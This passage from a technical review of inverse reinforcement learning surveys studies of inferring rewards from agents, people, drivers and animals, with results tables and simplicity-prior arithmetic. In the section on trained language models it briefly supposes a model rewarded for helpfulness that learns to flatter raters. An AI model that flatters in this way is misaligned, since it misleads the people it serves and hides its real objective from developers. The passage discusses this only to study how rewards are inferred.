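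The same effect appeared in a simulated car that had to merge into a lane. The four possible rewards differed in the weight they gave to speed, and assigning them equal probability gives a log loss of 1.386. The last two columns of the table come from a second method, which returns a single estimate of the reward instead of a posterior.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Share of the best return |
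|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two other cars whatever the reward, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. For the driver who planned the fewest steps ahead, the log loss is almost exactly what it would be if the behaviour had narrowed four candidates down to two. The last column shows again that the scores can rank estimates differently, since the most accurate estimate didn't earn the most. An estimate that barely resembled the true reward still earned 86% of the best return on the same task.

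These results depend on modelling the agent's bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed noisy rationality for agents with other biases, the inferred rewards could be worse than making no inference. A method that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than keeping the prior. In the icy gridworld, a short-sighted agent walks to the small reward because the large one is beyond its horizon. A method that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

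In many cases, modeling the right kind of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. When the method assumed a different mathematical form of short-sightedness from the agent's, the results were still better than when it assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for inferring rewards from people, though a real person has several biases at once, and psychologists may not have described them all.

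### Small errors in the behavioural model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate model of a person's behaviour always reduces the error in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

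Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers any record of behaviour with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model of the person. It shows that some true policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one and would most probably have produced exactly this record, yet leads to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's policy only at the recorded actions. A driver with such a policy would favour a steering angle of exactly 3.217 degrees and almost never choose 3.218. They consider such a policy contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

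Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, has to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the true and assumed policies),

where the average runs over the states that the person actually visits. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Their informal version of the condition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. They give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

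Experiments in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, then tested the idea. Small errors in the behavioural model did not produce large errors in the reward under several simulated biases, or under a bias derived from recordings of human players.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a mild error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong, because the theorem's limit on the error depends on c. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, and treat identifiability as a separate problem. Adding the refundable deposit on the two-lane road leaves every log-probability unchanged, so c is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the error. If the data determine some part of the reward only weakly, c is small and the limit is too high to be useful. A better behavioural model is therefore most valuable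 when the reward is already nearly identifiable.

The number of observations does not appear in the bound, and a longer record of the same person does not reduce the divergence between the true and assumed policies. Even a small error in the reward may also matter in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured distances between parameters because some environments greatly amplify small differences between two rewards, which makes a general bound on performance impossible.

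### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single expert with several people who demonstrate a task, none of them optimally. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on how far they fall short of the best possible return. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

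Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues also show that the set must shrink if ε is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on previously unvisited state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, the set must shrink when ε is below 0.004. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because the rewards in this framework add up to 1 over all pairs, so the average reward in a world of 1,000 pairs is only 0.001. With enough coverage, the remaining rewards can come arbitrarily close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator's policy is close to the best one.

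Maximum-likelihood methods tend to give more reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, although people often repeat their mistakes. Another standard kind of method learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Kim and colleagues prove that their own bound can be arbitrarily small on datasets where both kinds of method keep a fixed error. They report that experiments in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model agree with the theory.

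However, the surviving rewards can agree with one another and still be wrong. A constant reward survives any number of demonstrators, so Kim and colleagues need an additional rule to avoid choosing it. The limits on each person's shortfall also have to come from a source other than the demonstrations. If an experimenter believes that a clumsy demonstrator is nearly optimal, the method may discard the true reward, and later demonstrators can't restore it.

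*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies an observer who is also a participant. A ranger chooses how often to patrol each part of a reserve, and a poacher who knows the patrol policy responds with noisy rationality. The ranger wants to learn the poacher's reward in order to plan better patrols. The paper proves that in some games a ranger who never changes the patrol policy can't reliably find a good one, however many nights of data they collect.

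Poachers with different rewards can behave identically under one patrol policy and differently under another. In an invented game, a ranger guards the north of a reserve on half of all nights. One poacher values the north at 4 when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded, and another values it at 2 either way. Both value the south at 2. The north is worth 2 on average to each of them, so both go there half the time. If the ranger guards the north every night, the first poacher goes there on 12% of nights and the second still goes on 50%.

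Bergerault and colleagues therefore let the ranger choose patrols for what they will reveal. The loss from planning with an imperfect estimate then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving the loss takes four times as many interactions. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In their tests, which included a simulation of wildlife protection, choosing the interactions improved both the estimated reward and the patrols. Amin and Singh had made a similar case for experiments on a single agent. In a game, the experimenter can change the agent's situation just by behaving differently, which may be easier than arranging new transition probabilities.

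### Trained language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) extends the approach to systems that nobody programmed by hand. It uses IRL to reconstruct the goals developers used to train language models. Here the state can be the text so far, and the action can be the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

The correct reward is less clear for a language model than for a gridworld agent. In a gridworld, the experimenter's planner computes the policy from a chosen reward, so the agent has that reward by construction. A language model's developers also know the reward they used in training, but training only adjusts the network's weights, and the resulting policy may pursue something else. Suppose they reward a model for answers that raters find helpful, and IRL infers a reward for flattery. Comparing the inferred reward with the training reward can't show whether the inference is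 wrong or the model learned to flatter.

Language models have an advantage for testing Wentworth's argument because the low-level account already exists. A network's weights give the exact probability of every token. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes about 112 billion bits to write down. If that description predicted each token 0.1 bits better than a short account in terms of goals, it would become the more probable hypothesis after about 1.1 trillion tokens. A computer can generate that much text, whereas no one could record a driver's atoms.

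### The experimenter's list of candidates

In each of these studies the experimenter decided in advance what a reward could depend on. Chan and colleagues used 64 candidate rewards in their random worlds, and the true reward was always one of them. Shah and colleagues allowed any reward value on any square, which is a far larger set, but these rewards could still depend only on squares. Hong and colleagues fixed a list of parameters, and the poacher's reward was a weighted sum of features that the ranger already knew.

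None of the lists included a competing hypothesis at a lower physical level. A gridworld leaves little room for one, because the agent's physics consists only of the squares and the rules for moving between them. The agent has no cells or atoms whose behaviour a longer hypothesis could describe. These experiments can therefore show how a method chooses between rewards at one level of description, but not whether more data would make it switch to another level.

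The experiment closest to a test of Wentworth's claim is the one in which a network learned both a planner and a reward without starting from a near-optimal planner. The network could explain behaviour in almost any way, and it predicted well with a reward that was useless with any other planner. A direct test would need an agent that can be described on at least two levels, such as a small neural network that pursues a known goal, and a log that includes its internal activity. The experimenter could then compare a goal-level account with a mechanical account, penalizing each for its length, and track which scores better as the log grows.

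## Large records of human and animal behaviour

Researchers who study real people have no known reward to check their accounts of behaviour against, so they test those accounts indirectly. They predict the choices of new people or behaviour in a new setting, or they change something and see whether the account still holds. Prediction is the most common test, and some records of human choices are now large enough to show how well simple accounts perform as data accumulate.

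### Choosing between gambles

The clearest case is risky choice, in which people choose between two gambles, such as a sure £5 and a 40% chance of £15. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They fitted models to about 9,000 pairs, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

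The theories they compared run from simple to complex. Expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Expected utility replaces each payoff x with a utility u(x), so that a second £100 can be worth less than the first. Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a weight w(p), because people seem to treat a 1% chance as more than a hundredth of a certainty. A gamble's value is then

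V = Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ).

More general models let the payoffs and probabilities within a gamble combine in any way, and the most general models let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offers. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to search each class for the model that best fitted the choices. The table shows how often some of these models predicted which gamble most people would choose.

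| Model | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned u and w | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

The ranking depended on the amount of data. When the networks were trained on only as many pairs as earlier experiments had used, hand-written theories tended to beat them. A learned utility function needed about a quarter of the data to outperform the hand-written ones, and learned prospect theory needed about a fifth. Cumulative prospect theory beat the older version of prospect theory on small samples and did slightly worse on large ones.

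A model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) also outperformed the unconstrained network at first, but the network overtook it as the data grew. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), BEAST values a gamble by adding a best estimate of the average payoff to the results of mental sampling, which represent four behavioural tendencies.

When the dataset was small, psychological theory was very hard to do without. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition with 270 choice problems, of which the organisers kept 60 back as a test. Of the 20 models that teams submitted in time, only one used no psychological theory, and it came 16th. The organisers scored each model by the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next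 person better than the model did. The winning model, from a team that included Peterson and Stuart Russell, fed BEAST's predictions and other features to a machine-learning algorithm and scored 23.7. A purely psychological model came second with 22.7, and the theory-free model scored 15.2.

In a footnote to the same paper, Plonsky and colleagues point out that BEAST's predictions would have been just as useful to algorithms built from decision trees if every probability p had been replaced by 1 − p, because the algorithms would have learned to reverse them. This has some bearing on inferring goals. Reversed predictions are harmless inside a forecasting system, but anyone who acted on them directly would get everything backwards, as with the flipped pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs.

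The crossover formula predicts this change of ranking. However, the account that did best was not written at a lower physical level. Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which prospect theory did worst, and found pairs of gambles in which every outcome of one beats every outcome of the other, and pairs that set likely losses against high uncertainty. They then built the mixture of theories, which has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and uses small networks to set how much of each applies to a given pair. It predicted new problems as well as the unconstrained network did and needed less data. The large dataset therefore favoured an account that was more complex than the classic theories but that psychologists could still interpret.

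An account in terms of genes or neurons could hardly have done much better on this dataset. The unconstrained network receives everything in the record about each pair, so its score estimates how well anyone could predict the choices from that information.

The utility function is the part of these models that most resembles a reward. The learned function flattens as payoffs grow and differs between gains and losses, much as theorists had proposed. But predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other, which means that a gamble has no fixed value in the model. People may want different things from a gamble depending on the alternatives, or they may want the same thing every time and be bad at comparing, and the choices are consistent with both explanations.

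One of the mixture's two utility functions shows loss aversion, which means that it gives losses more weight than equal gains. If it counts losses double, a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £8 is worth −£3 on average instead of £1. An assistant acting for a person would need to know whether loss aversion is part of what the person wants or a mistake. It should turn the bet down in the first case and accept it in the second.

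Most of these scores are also for the average choice of many people, who may not share a utility function. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to individual participants, its mean squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a single model meant to predict how people learn, remember and explore as well as how they choose between gambles. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text to create a dataset called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of new ones, equal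 to 0.15% of the original number.

The table gives the average log loss per response, in natural logarithms. The cognitive models are specialised ones from the psychological literature.

| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
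| Three options, where the closest known task had two | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving a typical response a probability of 64%, and a loss of 0.56 to 57%. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

Some of the tests in new settings are less demanding than they look. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used parameters fitted to the two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 of random guessing. Psych-101 also contains tasks with more than three options, so Centaur had been trained on tasks with both fewer and more options than the new one. The logic questions came from a law school admission test. If the experiment kept that test's usual five answers, a uniform guess would have had a loss of 1.61, slightly better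 than Centaur's.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices and gave it the results. In a task with two options that give varying numbers of points, it earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8. In another test, it predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent, so its accuracy about people was not just general skill at games.

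A simplicity prior would still favour the cognitive models over Centaur on this evidence, at least if Centaur's length is counted naively. Llama's parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take 280 billion bits. Centaur's average advantage over the cognitive models is 0.13 before rounding, or about 0.19 bits per choice, so it would need some 1.5 trillion choices to offset that length. If the description language already included Llama, only the new parameters would count, but offsetting even these would take about nine billion choices, and Psych-101 has fewer than eleven million. Cleverer encodings could reduce the number of choices needed a good deal. Binz and colleagues instead judged models by how well they predicted new participants, which penalises a long model only if it overfits, and by that criterion the same data favour Centaur.

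Centaur contains no reward function, and nobody can read a participant's goals from it. A machine that used Centaur to decide what to do for someone would do roughly what that person would have done, including their mistakes, as would a machine that maximises the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair.

Centaur can, however, help researchers find an account they can read. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people count positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and on which lower is better.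 Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of counting ratings and following the more reliable expert scored 71.7, which matches Centaur, and can be written in a couple of lines.

The flexible model's advantage in this experiment came from capturing one regularity in how people use advice. People presumably wanted the better product, but an IRL method that assumed fully rational choice could have interpreted this regularity as a preference for whatever the first expert likes.

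Critics have objected that Centaur's predictions don't show that it works like a mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model can evidently match people closely on the kinds of data it was trained on and still lack one of the best-known limits of human memory. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning the model into a theory as the next step.

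### Routes in Google Maps

Unlike these two projects, Google set out to infer a reward, and did so on a much larger scale, to recommend routes that people would like. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used a road network with 200 million states, each a segment of road. Their demonstrations were trips people made over two weeks with the app's navigation on, split by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation.

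The rewards tested varied greatly in size. The smallest was a weighted sum of features such as travel time, distance and road type. The largest added a neural network to a separate adjustable number for every link in the road network. A penalty kept these numbers small, which amounts to a crude simplicity prior. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the person's actual route in nine test cities. Two-wheelers are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

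| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and one number per link | about 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

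More complex rewards predicted better, though the size of the gain depends on the score. For cars, the reward with one number per link matched more routes than the weighted sum of features, but its average log loss was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the weighted sum, because its wrong predictions were far too confident. Adding the neural network reduced the loss to 2.9.

The choice of planner mattered less than the choice of reward. With the largest reward model, a planner that always takes the best route matched 46.8% of car routes, while three planners that allow for noise matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. The best of these considers all possible routes for the next ten steps and assumes the single best route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way. The evidence is slight, because this planner's lead over standard maximum-entropy IRL is 0.2 percentage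 points and the paper counts differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122.

One of their examples shows that some of the 360 million numbers correct for errors in the map. The map marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, and gave it a high penalty. People drive through anyway, because the gate is never closed and the alternative is long and narrow. The method corrected the prediction by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. Someone who read this reward as a description of drivers' preferences would wrongly conclude that they like that segment of road. If the owner closed the gate, the same reward would still make the model favour routes through it.

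The correction is useful to Google, which aims to suggest good routes on today's roads. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. They also found that a reward fitted to one region predicted less well in another, which they attribute to local preferences. A reward that encoded errors in the local map would also predict less well elsewhere.

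The reward can at least handle trips to new destinations because the destination is specified separately, whereas a copied policy would need a different set of choices for every destination. The final worldwide model matched 49.6% of car routes in the validation data, compared with 42.8% for a baseline using travel time and hand-set penalties.

### What a reward can absorb

A learned reward can absorb facts about the traveller that are missing from the data, as well as map errors like the gate in Nottingham. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, warns that a reward may take in people's beliefs, the constraints on them and the way the data were collected. A person who seems to like staying at home may have a child to look after or no transport they can use.

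The main example is a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may mind the price, or may have to drop a child at school by a deadline. They may have no car that day or not know about the road. They may have used the road during a gap in the GPS record, or other drivers may have made it too slow. Whichever of these six explanations is true, a sufficiently flexible reward can fit the apparent detour by making the road unattractive. More days of the same commute would make the estimate of how unattractive the road is more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct.

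Tran and colleagues recommend putting known prohibitions into the list of possible actions instead of the reward. The difference matters when conditions change. A model that represents a closed road as a penalty of 20 units will route cars through the barrier once the penalty for the detour reaches 21. For constraints that don't appear in the data, such as childcare, they suggest surveys, repeated tasks and records of which options each person had. They consider it very hard to learn the reward and the constraints together from behaviour alone.

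They also note that navigation users in the Google data may have taken a route because the app proposed it, so their trips may not show what travellers in general prefer. Some of the inferred reward could reflect the app's earlier recommendations.

The randomness in people's routes may come from unseen influences on their choices, as in economists' models, or from noise, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that no record of behaviour can tell the two apart. Suppose a driver takes the coast road on one trip in ten. An assistant should leave the driver to it if this is a passing taste, but speak up if it is a mistake.

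Interventions could separate some of these explanations. Telling the commuter about the toll road will change their route if they avoid it only because they don't know about it, but not if they mind the price. But such evidence is scarce. Tran and colleagues, reviewing work up to August 2026, find good evidence that the methods work on large networks, cope with incomplete trajectories and generate plausible daily schedules, but much less evidence on responses to actual interventions or on transfer between networks. For example, a study of taxis in Shanghai predicted trips to destinations that were absent from the training data, but this doesn't show that the reward would still hold after a new toll or in another city.

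### Worms and mice

Experimenters can intervene on animals far more freely than on commuters. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) studied the worm *C. elegans*, which seeks out a temperature at which it grew up with food and avoids one at which it went hungry. The researchers tracked worms on a surface that was warmer at one end and inferred a strategy from their movements. The fed worms' strategy depended on both the temperature and how it was changing, while the starved worms' depended only on the temperature.

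The intervention helps identify the worms' goal, because changing only whether they had food reversed their temperature preference, which a fixed liking for warmth or cold can't explain. It is still unclear whether a fed worm wants the temperature or the food that used to come with it. The biologists also knew beforehand that fed and starved worms move in opposite directions, so the inferred strategy added detail to a goal they had recognised.

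Mice change goals more often, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke et al., 2025) divides a long recording into stretches, each with its own reward, and lets the reward depend on where the animal has recently been. On recordings of real animals, this method predicted behaviour better than versions without the dependence on history. Part of the result can be checked, because some of the mice were thirsty and in a maze with a single source of water. A reward map that gave the water no value would be hard to believe.

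The dependence on history is harder to check. Suppose a mouse rarely turns back the way it came. A model can describe this as a reward for new places or as a habit of walking on. Both versions predict the same path and the mouse can't report which is correct, so the choice between planner and reward is again ambiguous.

### How far these records are from atoms

A longer account can save at most as many bits as the shorter one loses, which limits how much extra length each dataset could justify. The cognitive models have an average loss of 0.56 nats per choice on Psych-101, or about 0.81 bits. If that average holds for the whole dataset, their total loss is about 8.6 million bits. Under a simplicity prior, even a perfect predictor could overtake them only if it were less than 8.6 million bits longer.

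A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so a list of them at one bit each would be around 10²¹ times the limit. A list of the hundred trillion or so connections in one brain, at the same rate, would be more than ten million times the limit. A single human genome takes about six billion bits, which is 700 times the limit. These figures are for one person, and Psych-101 pools data from 60,092 people.

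The Google data leave room for a longer description because a route contains more choices. The worldwide model has a log loss of 8.19 nats per route, or about 12 bits. Over 110 million routes, that comes to roughly 1.3 billion bits, which is still fewer than it would take to describe one genome.

The records are also coarse. Google's trips list road segments but not the driver's hand and eye movements. The finest measurements that Binz and colleagues used were brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices. They divided the whole cortex into 100 regions, each containing well over a hundred million neurons on average, and averaged the signal within each region. Centaur's internal states predicted these signals better than Llama's did, but the signals can't be used to distinguish between accounts that differ in the behaviour of single cells, let alone atoms.

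An account can be thousands or even hundreds of thousands of bits longer than a classic theory and still fit easily within these limits. Accounts of this length can describe habits, the effect of context on a choice, or a limited planning horizon. Wentworth thought such intermediate levels of description might need much less data than a description at the level of atoms. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories is one of these intermediate accounts. Finer recordings would raise the limits by giving every account more to predict, though much of the added data would be muscle and nerve activity.
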